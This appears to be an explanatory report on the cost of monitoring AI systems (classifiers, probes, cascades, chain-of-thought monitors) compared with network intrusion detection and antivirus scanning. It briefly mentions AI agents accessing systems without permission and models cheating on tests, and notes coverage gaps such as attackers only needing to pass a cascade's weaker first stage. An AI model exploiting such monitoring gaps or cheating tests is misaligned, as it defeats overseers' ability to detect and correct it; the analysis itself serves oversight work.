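# The Cost of Monitoring AI Systems Compared with the Cost of Running Them

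## How the cost of monitoring is counted

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system reads, reasons, writes and does for signs of harm. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to give instructions for making weapons, or an unattended coding program might start accessing systems without permission. Checking takes computer time and sometimes human time. Developers usually express the cost as monitoring overhead, which is the cost of monitoring divided by the cost of running the monitored system.

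Published overheads for the newest monitoring systems range from about 1% to about 20%. The low figure comes from Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* and covers the filters that guard the company's Claude models against misuse. The high figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and covers a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's models. Some of the gap exists because the two systems do different work, but the companies also measure overhead against different totals. Anthropic's 1% is a share of the computing that one model, Claude Opus 4.0, needs to serve its traffic. OpenAI's 20% is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", and OpenAI does not monitor everything. A third convention measures overhead against all of a company's computing, including training runs and idle machines.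 *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses this convention in a proposal to make AI companies disclose what their chips are doing.

### Terms

A monitor is a program, model or person that examines an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions for signs of harm. It is very often a second AI model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models this way. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes monitoring a model during use from auditing it before release and investigating incidents afterwards. Bills tend not to separate monitoring clearly from investigation, because an alert usually leads to an investigation.

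Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and engineers measure the computation per token in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a common rule of thumb is two FLOP per token for every parameter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to a small model with 4 billion parameters and get about 8 billion FLOP per token.

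Monitoring can therefore get expensive, since a monitor a quarter the size of the model it guards does about a quarter as much computation when it reads the same tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that, in an older generation of models, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. A linear probe avoids most of that cost because it is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations (the internal numbers that the model computes anyway) instead of processing the text again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put one such probe at 377,000 FLOP per token, roughly 20,000 times less than the small model above.

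Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. The base rate is the share of items (messages, actions or whole sessions) that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

The timing of monitoring also matters. A blocking monitor must approve an output or action before it takes effect. An after-the-fact monitor examines the record later and raises an alert that someone must then act on. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. That may be soon enough to interrupt a slow intrusion, but it is too late to take back an answer a user has already read.

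### What the bill contains

The 1% and 20% figures count only compute, which is also the easiest item to estimate. For the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, drew 1,000 exchanges at random from Claude.ai traffic, averaged the lengths of the prompts and replies, and calculated how many tokens each classifier would have to read and write. Such an estimate applies to the sampled traffic, and the percentage can change for the same monitors if users move from short questions to long documents.

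Blocking monitors in particular can delay the reply. A probe finishes while the guarded model is still writing, so it adds almost no delay. A separate classifier that checks replies has to process each new stretch of text after the model produces it, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say requires at least one extra pass through the classifier. A small classifier that checks only prompts can run alongside the guarded model without delaying the first word of the reply.

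After-the-fact monitoring needs stored logs. Text takes up only a few bytes per token, but activations take far more. The model in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' probe example has 46 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. Storing every activation at two bytes per number would take about 377 kilobytes per token, nearly 100,000 times the space of the text. Probes therefore make sense mainly as live monitors, so later checks have to work from the transcript.

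Monitoring costs also include human review and the harmless work that a monitor wrongly stops. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 1,000 of them. A false alarm can also halt hours of work by an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority flag is false. The 20% figure excludes the cost of the machines and people waiting on that activity.

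Fixed costs, which do not grow with traffic, include building the monitor, training it and paying people to attack it (red-teaming). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and some 198,000 attempts on their final system alone. A developer with a billion users can spread these costs over far more traffic than a small developer can. Lost time is also a fixed cost. OpenAI halted one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring to more of its research. For a company racing its competitors, the delay may have cost more than the compute.

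### The cost of a cascade

Most large monitoring systems are cascades: a cheap monitor sees everything and passes suspicious items to a costlier one. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's monitors, traces it to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on spotting objects in images, where a cheap first layer threw out the great majority of negatives and left the expensive computation for the ambiguous remainder. The share of items that one stage passes to the next is the escalation rate, and for two stages Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as

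total cost = cost of stage 1 + escalation rate × cost of stage 2.

In a hypothetical cascade, stage 1 costs 1% of what the guarded model costs to run, stage 2 costs 20%, and stage 1 escalates 5% of items to stage 2. The cascade then costs 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 2% of the model's inference cost, compared with 20% for running stage 2 on every item. If stage 1 escalated 25% of items instead, the cascade's cost would triple to 6%.

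The formula also reproduces a real case. In one cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the cost of stage 2 set at 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage makes up 77% of it, which is the share they report. The cheaper monitor accounted for most of the cost because it processed all the traffic, so replacing it with a probe was the obvious next way to save money.

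Real escalation rates are not far from the invented 5%. The first stage of Anthropic's later system passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and a cascade at Google passes on about 8%, according to *Exstill* (2026), which compares the large developers' monitors. Nearly all escalated items are harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the rate over harmless items only, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. On that assumption, the escalation rate is the false positive rate of stage 1. If an operator makes stage 1 more sensitive so that it misses less, stage 2 uses more compute.

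The formula does not include what the cascade misses. An item that stage 1 clears never reaches stage 2, so an attacker only has to get past the weaker monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly worse first stage could help attackers significantly.

A third stage adds a third term, the product of both escalation rates and the cost of stage 3. If stage 3 is a person, this term can be much larger than the others. Suppose an item costs one cent to run and a human review costs $5, or 500 times as much. If stage 2 sends a reviewer one in a thousand of the items it sees, one item in 20,000 overall reaches a person. Human review then adds 2.5% to the cost of running the model, more than the two automatic stages together, so operators have good reason to keep it very rare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the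 oversight of agents working inside the company. According to Park's Korean-language summary of it (2026), in August 2026 monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

### What to divide by

The total compute a developer uses for monitoring depends partly on coverage, the share of its inference compute that is monitored. Suppose the developer in the two-stage example has 1,000 units of compute, uses 400 of them for inference and monitors half of that inference. If the monitor uses 2% as much compute as the inference it checks, monitoring those 200 units takes 4 units. That is 2% of monitored inference, 1% of all inference and 0.4% of all compute. Coverage has to be measured as a share of compute rather than of conversations, because a developer that monitors only its long agent sessions might be monitoring a tenth of its sessions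 but half of its inference compute.

OpenAI's 20% cannot be converted this way because the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, a gap noted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company-wide figure would be 2% if the monitored inference were a tenth of OpenAI's compute, and 10% if it were half.

In an invented disclosure by Dean and Larsen, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 21%, including the small part whose data the company later trains on. Depending on the convention, the company could honestly report the overhead of those classifiers as 4% of all its compute or as about a fifth of the compute it uses to serve customers. The proposal would have companies log every monitoring job with its chip-hours, its tokens and a pointer to the work it monitors, so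 an auditor could calculate the overhead on any basis.

The overhead percentage also depends on which model is being guarded. A classifier that costs 20% as much to run as a large model costs as much as a model one fifth the size. Anthropic states its 1% overhead relative to Opus 4.0, but measured how often the system refuses harmless requests on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic sells Sonnet at a lower price, so the overhead on it could well be higher. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list the same system with a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5%, but this is a percentage of the previous classifiers' cost, not the model's.

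Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. One percent of that is almost $100 million a quarter, much more than one percent of spending on inference for a single model.

### What reliability adds to the price

A monitor's overhead is hard to judge without its detection rate and false positive rate. Most automatic monitors score each item and flag those above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more harmless work, and the monitor itself costs no more to run. Even a useless monitor can detect all harm by flagging everything. Catching more harm at the same false positive rate requires a better monitor.

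Better monitors usually need more compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers at four sizes, using roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute, and compared how well they caught prompts about biological weapons at low false positive rates. Larger classifiers did better, but some other monitors did as well with less compute. Two of the three probes, at perhaps 0.1% and about 3%, performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. The third, also at perhaps 0.1%, did worse than the smallest classifier. Retraining only the last layer of the guarded model, at perhaps 4%, roughly matched the 25% classifier. (The "perhaps" figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential.) Nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly, so the ranking might change under a determined attack.

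An operator can also pay for a monitor to reason longer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, finds that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it has more compute for reasoning. It improves faster with added compute if it can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Part of the cost of monitoring is labour. When UK AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating on its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Reducing false positives is worth this much effort because harm is rare. When the base rate is low enough, most flags are false even if the false positive rate is tiny, a problem that computer network operators had encountered earlier. How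 reliable a monitor has to be depends on what the monitored system could do undetected. METR suggests that measurements of monitors' performance could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

### Older monitoring as a guide

Network operators inspect traffic for intruders, antivirus programs scan files, and social platforms screen posts. All three look for rare harm amid mostly harmless activity, against opponents who adapt. They have done this long enough that their costs may give some indication of where the costs of AI monitoring will settle.

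Comparing AI monitoring with virus scanning could lead to an estimate of monitoring costs that is too low or too high. An AI monitor often has to interpret what it reads, including reasoning by a model more capable than itself, and UK AISI is concerned with how well oversight will work as capabilities advance. If monitors have to grow along with the models they monitor, their cost will grow too, unlike the cost of scanning a file for a known virus. On the other hand, a linear probe reuses the monitored model's computation for nearly all of its own, which a virus scanner cannot do.

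## Intrusion detection on computer networks

A network intrusion detection system is a program that monitors the traffic on a computer network for signs of attack, such as someone guessing passwords or an infected machine contacting its controller. Three especially well-known open-source systems are Zeek, Snort and Suricata. Vern Paxson created Zeek, originally called Bro, at Berkeley Lab in the 1990s. Snort and Suricata compare traffic with long lists of rules, which engineers write in two very similar languages. *How It's Made* (2026), a paper on how engineers develop those rules, describes Suricata as the de facto standard.

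### From packet to alert

The detector first needs access to the traffic. Berkeley Lab copies it with optical taps on its fibre connections, as Stoffer, Sharma and Krous explain in *100G Intrusion Detection* (2015). A detector that works on a copy cannot slow the network down, but it can only react after a packet has gone past. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop a packet before it arrives. It is the network equivalent of a blocking monitor, and it delays everyone's traffic if it falls behind.

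Next, the detector has to reassemble the data from each connection before searching it. Computers send data in packets, small chunks that can get lost or arrive out of order, and a suspicious string may start in one packet and finish in the next. Reassembly requires some memory for every open connection.

The detector then compares the reassembled traffic with its rules. A Suricata rule starts with a header, which gives the protocol, the direction of the traffic and the action to take. The body lists the strings or patterns that have to appear, and where. One rule in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), on designing rules that raise fewer useless alerts, flags web requests for programs with very short names, a habit of some malware. Most of its length goes on exceptions for antivirus companies and other legitimate sites whose downloads look the same. (Antivirus software on the device can scan the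 downloaded file itself.)

Other rules concern behaviour over time. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a research centre where Zeek raised an alert when one server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. No single packet in such a scan has to look suspicious. If several servers share the work of detection, they also have to exchange data, because each might otherwise receive too little of the scan's traffic to detect it.

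Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team responsible for an organisation's computer security. Software there combines them with logs from servers and other tools, and an analyst triages them, deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack and how to respond.

### The computing bill

In 2014 Berkeley Lab began building an intrusion detector for a connection that can carry 100 billion bits per second (100 Gbps). Two switches divide the traffic among five servers with 12 processor cores each. Every server runs ten copies of the detection software, Bro, and each copy can analyse roughly 1 Gbps, for a total capacity of 50 Gbps. The hardware, including a year of support for most of it, cost less than $400,000, or at most $8,000 per Gbps of capacity.

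The system looks much more expensive per Gbps of actual traffic, up to $130,000–200,000, because the lab's sustained traffic was only 2–3 Gbps. But traffic peaked at 24 Gbps, and a detector that falls behind lets packets through unexamined. Stoffer and colleagues report that the processors were about 20% busy on average and that the cluster still missed around 0.05% of packets, rising to 3–4% at the worst moments. The cost of a live monitor therefore depends on both peak and average traffic.

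Snort can need more than a hundred cores to inspect 100 Gbps. A 2020 demonstration video by Zhao, Sadok and colleagues, *snort_baseline.mp4*, shows it handling about 0.8 Gbps per core, which implies 125 cores. Dark Reading's *Researchers Say They've Developed Fastest Open Source IDS/IPS* gives the team's range as 100 to 700 cores. The team built a much cheaper alternative, Pigasus, which follows Snort's rules but does most of the processing on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for one task. In *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server* (2020), Zhao and colleagues report that Pigasus handles 100 Gbps with one FPGA and an average of five cores, using 38 times less power than processors alone.

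Pigasus filters traffic in a cascade. According to a blog summary of the Pigasus paper under the same title (2020), the FPGA reassembles the traffic and runs a series of string tests that take little compute. Only the 5% of packets that these tests don't rule out go on to the processor for full matching, which is close to the escalation rates of the AI cascades at Anthropic and Google.

The designers moved almost the whole pipeline onto the chip because speeding up string matching alone would leave too much work for the processor. String matching takes more processor time than any other task in Snort, but even an infinitely fast accelerator for it would raise throughput by only 85%, and Snort would still need 166 cores to reach 100 Gbps.

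A later project, described in *PAMO* (Sismis, Evrard and colleagues, 2025), ran into the same limit when it moved the first stage of Suricata's pattern matching to an accelerator on the network card. The system handled more than 80 Gbps of traffic from a campus with about 30,000 users, up to 40% more than Suricata in software, and the total cost per gigabit fell by up to 28%. *PAMO at Middleware’25* (2025), a short post about the work, reports the 40% gain for a single core, on which the first stage needed only about a sixth of the processor time it had needed before. Those two figures imply that this stage had taken only about a third of the total processor time.

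Two other figures come from ordinary processors. *IDSForge* (2026), which tests a way of adding machine-learned rules to Suricata, reports 7.8 Gbps on a 16-core processor. In *Number of CPU cores for 100Gbps*, a discussion on Zeek's user forum, an operator recalls a 24-core server handling 5–10 Gbps with spare capacity. The operator warns that speed depends heavily on the traffic and on which analysis scripts are running.

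nDPI, an open-source library, needs relatively little compute. It mostly identifies the kind of traffic a connection carries and flags some risky features, without running a full set of Snort or Suricata rules. Deri and Cardigliano's *Line-Rate Cybersecurity* reports a measured speed of almost 11 Gbps on one core and estimates that 100 Gbps would need at least 10–16 cores.

The table scales these results proportionally to 100 Gbps. The traffic, rules and processors all differed, so only large gaps between the results mean much.

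| System | Main work | Hardware for 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Pigasus (Zhao and colleagues) | Snort rules | 5 cores and 1 FPGA |
| nDPI (Deri and Cardigliano) | Identifying traffic types | 10–16 cores |
| Bro at Berkeley Lab (Stoffer and colleagues) | Protocol analysis and scripts | 120 cores, at design capacity |
| Snort (Dark Reading) | Snort rules | 100–700 cores |
| Suricata (*IDSForge*) | Learned rules | About 205 cores |
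| Zeek (forum operator) | Protocol analysis and scripts | 240–480 cores |

These figures leave out the computing needed to carry the traffic, so they are not overheads in the sense used for AI. Deri and Cardigliano measured one such overhead by connecting nDPI to Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Inspection added 2–5% to Netfilter's own processing. The overhead is this low because nDPI usually identifies a connection from its first four to eight packets, and the operating system handles the rest without further inspection. Inspection therefore adds almost nothing to long connections, but proportionally more to a lookup of a website's address, which may take only one or two packets.

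Full inspection must cost considerably more than 2–5%, since it checks the contents of far more packets against thousands of rules. At Berkeley Lab, one switch had room for three 100-gigabit links in both directions, while analysing 50 Gbps took five servers. By this rough comparison, thorough inspection needs more equipment than moving the same packets around a building. Its share of a whole network's budget would be smaller, because that budget also covers long-distance cables and the rest of the network.

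### Why most alerts are false

Someone also has to investigate the alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that even a very accurate detector can waste most of that person's time, because when intrusions are rare, most alerts can be false.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers log a million audit records a day. An audit record is an entry in a computer's log of what its users and programs do. The site suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records. So 20 records in a million are part of an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The share of alerts that are true is then

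(base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

Suppose the detector catches all 20 harmful records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. It raises about 30 alerts a day, of which 10, or one in three, are false. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000 instead, it raises about 1,000 false alerts along with the 20 true ones, and 98% of alerts are false.

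The detection rate matters much less here than the false positive rate. If the detector catches only 70% of harmful records but keeps the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, 58% of its alerts are true, compared with 67% if it caught them all. Axelsson doubted that real systems could achieve such a low false positive rate while catching at least half of attacks.

Grouping records together reduces the workload, but most alarms are still false. If the detector judges events of ten records each, the site has 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps check that many, but only two in 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person to soon learn to ignore them all. An AI developer faces a similar choice between flagging single messages and flagging whole sessions.

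Axelsson's numbers were assumptions about a hypothetical site. He predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more harmless records while intrusions would probably not increase as fast.

### Inside security operations centres

Yang and colleagues studied 115 million real Zeek alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users. From late 2020 to mid-2022, the center's system raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Software dealt with 45% automatically, mostly by blocking the sender's address, which left about 13,800 a day for a security team of nine. If all nine had worked eight hours every day of the year on nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds per alert, clearly too little to investigate each one.

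Only 1,114 of the alerts in that period, or 0.01%, related to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. The researchers could not confidently classify the remaining 24%.

Even 0.01% is probably too high an estimate of how often alerts revealed a break-in, because a single attack seems to account for nearly all of it. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. Zeek raised no alert during the break-in. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., when the intruder used the server to scan other machines, and about 1,100 more followed. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11. An intruder who had not scanned other machines might have stayed much longer. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed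 four of the 11 successful attacks in the four years of data.

Investigating a confirmed attack takes a lot of staff time too. Across the centre's longer records, 65% of attacks with named investigators needed at least two. Investigations took an average of 53 days from start to finish, but the number of hours worked is unknown.

Other centres report similar volumes. The one in *Ruling the Unruly* averaged about 46,000 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 76,000, which makes staffing very hard to plan. But only about 41 different rules produced a typical day's alerts, so an engineer can remove a great many alerts at once by fixing one noisy rule. Part of the work of monitoring is therefore maintaining the rules.

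Many "false" alerts correctly detect something that turns out to be benign. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and they concluded that it mostly reflected these benign triggers. Snort, for example, correctly reports outdated versions of Java, but many companies knowingly keep them. Other alerts come from crude rules. One customer apparently sold folding tables, and every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm because the phrase is also a database command that attackers use. The analysts could not turn the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

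The survey was too small to give reliable percentages, but 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The interviews suggest that much of the effort goes into learning about the local network. In one centre, neither the analysts nor the network team sitting next to them recognised a surge of strange traffic, and the analysts spent time on it before learning that it came from a new security tool.

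Ignored alerts can be very costly. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system detected the malware and raised an alarm, which one security team passed to another that took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off because an automatic response to a false alarm could interrupt the business. Most centres avoid automatic responses for the same reason.

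People probably cost more than computers in this kind of monitoring. Berkeley Lab's hardware cost less than $80,000 a year, assuming it lasted five years. A team of nine, the size of the Illinois team, would cost $1.35 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. The two figures come from different institutions, and security staff do much besides reading network alerts. But even if alerts took only a fifth of their time, that work would cost $270,000 a year, more than three times the cost of the hardware.

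AI could change this part of the bill most. Having a language model take a first look at all 13,800 daily alerts, reading 10,000 tokens of context for each, would cost about $275 a day, or $100,000 a year, at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. That is less than the cost of one analyst. It is unclear how much triage AI has taken over by 2026. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, published in 2022, only two of the 20 staff used tools based on machine learning, and 18 thought that people had to remain involved in detection and early analysis. A model with no information about the new security tool would have had the same difficulty as the analysts, so the savings depend partly on giving the model access to that kind of information.

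### Traffic growth and encryption

Intrusion detectors have also had to stop examining all traffic. Traffic on the research network that serves Berkeley Lab roughly doubled every 18 months for ten years, about a hundredfold increase. Stoffer and colleagues warned that organisations might weaken their monitoring requirements to get faster networks running sooner.

An intrusion detection system can reduce its workload by skipping the traffic that seems least worth inspecting. On a scientific network, a few very large transfers make up most of the volume. When the detection system Bro recognises one of these transfers, it tells the switch to stop sending it the contents, a technique called shunting. The switch still passes on the packets that open and close the connection, so Bro can log its size and duration. In one set of measurements, shunting reduced the traffic that Bro had to analyse from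 about 10 Gbps to 1 Gbps.

Shunting can save 90% of the work by reducing coverage. It is safe only if the skipped traffic is harmless. The lab shunted certain scientific transfers and connections larger than 2 gigabytes, so an attacker who knew this could put something harmful late in a large transfer. *XNET* (2026) uses a more dynamic method to choose which traffic to keep, and removed 75% of a test mix before it reached Suricata. The risk is similar, because Suricata cannot raise an alert about packets it never receives.

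Encryption also reduces what detectors can cover. Most web traffic is now readable only at its two ends, so a rule that searches it for a suspicious phrase finds nothing. Detectors instead use what is still visible: the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt, the sizes and timing of packets, and the addresses at each end. Deri and Cardigliano describe how this visible information is shrinking too. The current encryption standard, TLS 1.3, hides the certificate that identifies a website, and an extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the website's name.

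The remaining clues are less reliable. A common method turns a program's opening message into a "fingerprint", but Deri and Cardigliano found that Apple's Safari browser produced different fingerprints when it resumed an earlier connection. The fingerprint of an Android private-browsing app also matched unrelated traffic from Macs. nDPI therefore combines several weak signals before it flags a connection as risky. Reading only the opening exchange takes little computation, which helps explain the 2–5% overhead, but much of the saving comes from skipping content that the detector could not interpret anyway. AI developers do not have this problem with their own services, since they can read the text that goes into and out of their models.

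### Why anomaly detection struggled

Rules mostly catch attacks that someone anticipated. Anomaly detection tries to catch the rest by learning what normal traffic looks like and flagging deviations. Researchers had proposed many such systems, but operators rarely used them, and Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why in *Outside the Closed World*.

Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike anything it has been shown. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shopping site loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

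Sommer and Paxson also describe a semantic gap, in which an analyst learns that traffic is unusual but not whether it is an attack or what to do next. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events happen all the time, as with the surge from the new security tool. Researchers also had trouble testing their systems fairly, because organisations seldom share real traffic and attackers adapt once they know how a detector works.

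Later researchers have tried to overcome these obstacles. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) treats the detection of unfamiliar attacks as an opportunity for better machine learning. *IDSForge* addresses the semantic gap and the cost of deployment by turning a trained model into ordinary rules that specify ranges for measurable features of a connection, so an analyst can see which ranges set off an alert. Suricata loaded 15,850 of these rules in a fraction of a second, and they added only 0.31% to processor use, so processing demands are no longer much of an obstacle to using a learned detector.

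Accuracy is harder to judge. *IDSForge* achieved F1 scores above 97.5% in live tests. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are true, but precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A hypothetical detector that scores 97.5% on both measures in a test where one connection in five is an attack has a false positive rate of about 0.6%. At Axelsson's base rate of 2 in 100,000, only about three in every 1,000 of its alerts would be true. A detector with a high test score can therefore still have the alert problem that Sommer and Paxson described.

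Anomaly detection may be more useful when applied to alerts than to raw network traffic. In the Illinois data, machines averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour period, while the hacked database server had 1,100. An analyst looking for machines with unusually many alerts would have found it immediately. This method takes little computation because it processes thousands of alerts a day instead of billions of packets, but it can only find intruders who have already set off alerts.

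## Malware scanning on computers and phones

Malware is software that harms or exploits the people whose devices run it, for example by stealing their passwords or encrypting their files for ransom. Antivirus programs look for it on the device itself. The browser decrypts a downloaded file before saving it to disk, so encrypted connections hinder these programs less than they hinder network detectors. WatchGuard, a security company, reports that 96% of the malware it blocked had travelled over encrypted connections.

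Most antivirus programs are blocking monitors. A component inside the operating system intercepts each attempt to open or run a file, and the user waits while the program scans it. The scan therefore has to finish within a fraction of a second, on a computer that the owner wants to use for other things.

### From hash lookup to sandbox

A hash lookup takes less computation than any other check. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes. The scanner looks the number up in a list of known malware. A modern processor can hash a 10-megabyte file in roughly a hundredth of a second. However, changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so the lookup can miss a slightly altered copy of known malware.

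Signatures are more flexible. A signature is a byte pattern that analysts have found in a family of malware, and one good signature can match thousands of slightly different files. The scanner searches for all its signatures in one pass through the file, much as Snort searches packets.

Heuristics are rules of thumb for files that match no signature. The scanner adds up suspicious features, such as code that looks encrypted or functions for recording keystrokes, and flags the file if the total is too high. In many products, a machine-learned classifier now scores the file.

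The next methods run the program, which takes much more computation. An emulator, a simulated computer inside the scanner, executes the first part of the program. Malware that unpacks itself at the start then reveals its real code, which the scanner can search for signatures. A sandbox is a complete virtual machine where the program can run for longer. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), a test of commercial malware detectors, gives an idea of the time involved. In each trial, a fresh virtual machine received one file, waited an average of 90 seconds, ran the file and waited another 90 seconds. Three minutes is too long to wait for a program to open, so antivirus companies mostly run sandboxes on their own servers.

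Behavioural monitoring follows programs while they run on the user's device. It might stop a program that deletes backups and then starts encrypting documents. It can catch malware that got past every earlier check, but it uses computing power for as long as the device is on. Lase, a research system described in *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025), records events from inside the core of Windows and slows file operations by 1.74–5.31%. Lase only keeps records for investigators, so a product that also judged each event would presumably use more computing power.

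Scanning at intervals takes far less processor time than monitoring continuously. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a scanner that searches company laptops for AI agents that staff have installed without permission. One scan of a workstation with about 350 running processes used 0.4 seconds of processor time, partly because the scanner examines only relevant processes. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds a day, or about 0.01% of one core's time. However, an agent may already have done harm by the time an hourly scan detects it.

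A cloud lookup takes almost no computation on the device, but it requires a connection and a short wait. The device sends the file's hash, or a description of the file, to the antivirus company's servers, which reply with a verdict. If the servers have no record of the file, they may request a copy and check it with the slower methods.

### Skipping files already checked

An antivirus program rarely has to run all of these checks. After scanning a file, it can store the result and skip the file until the contents change or new malware signatures arrive. It can also skip checks for programs that are on an allow-list of known harmless software or digitally signed by a reputable publisher.

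*Performance Test April 2026* (2026), by the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, shows the effect of this caching in 20 consumer products on a cheap Windows 11 computer. The laboratory timed some tasks on both the first and later runs and put each product into one of four speed classes. Four products were only "mediocre" when a set of files was first copied, but all 20 were "very fast" on later runs. Only seven were "very fast" when documents were first opened in Office and Acrobat, compared with 16 on later runs.

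Malware scanning on phones depends even more on reuse. Google (2026) says Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android, scans over 350 billion apps a day. With roughly three billion Android devices in use, that is more than 100 apps per device per day. Nearly all of them must be copies of apps Google has seen before. If Google ran every scanned app in a sandbox for three minutes, it would need about 730 million virtual machines running continuously.

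Skipping files creates the same kind of risk as letting large transfers bypass a network detector. In 2020, attackers hid a back door in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, which was a good reason for security software to trust it.

AI monitors can save much less by reusing earlier results. Millions of people install identical copies of a program, but few chatbot conversations repeat word for word, so a monitor has to check most of them from scratch.

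### Measured slowdowns

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, measures how much security software slows a computer, in percent. Testers time everyday tasks on two computers without security software, one standard and one high-end, then install a product and time the same tasks again (Selinger, 2026, *The best security solutions for Windows 11*). The table shows results from May and June 2026 tests of McAfee Total Protection, taken from AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026), which also gives an industry average.

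| Task | Average, standard PC | Average, high-end PC | McAfee, standard PC | McAfee, high-end PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing applications | 30% | 22% | 6% | 7% |
| Opening websites | 14% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Launching applications | 12% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Copying files | 4% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Downloading applications | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scanning slows installation the most, probably because installation puts many unfamiliar programs on the disk at once and the scanner has no stored results for them. But people rarely install software, so a 30% delay there matters less than a 12% delay in launching applications.

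Antivirus software lowers a computer's performance on ordinary office work by about 5%. AV-Comparatives ran a standard benchmark of office tasks on a computer that scored 100 without antivirus software. With it, the scores ranged from 97.4 for Malwarebytes to 86.6 for Sophos, with a median of about 94.6. Four products lowered the score by around 13 points each, and the other 16 lowered it by less than nine.

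The products rank differently on different tasks. Malwarebytes had the best office score but was the slowest at opening documents. Twelve products were "very fast" at creating and unpacking archives, seven were "fast", and one, Total Defense, was "mediocre". AV-Comparatives combines the speed classes and the office benchmark into an "impact score", which ranges from 3.3 for McAfee to 33.4 for Sophos. The scores are penalty points, not percentage slowdowns.

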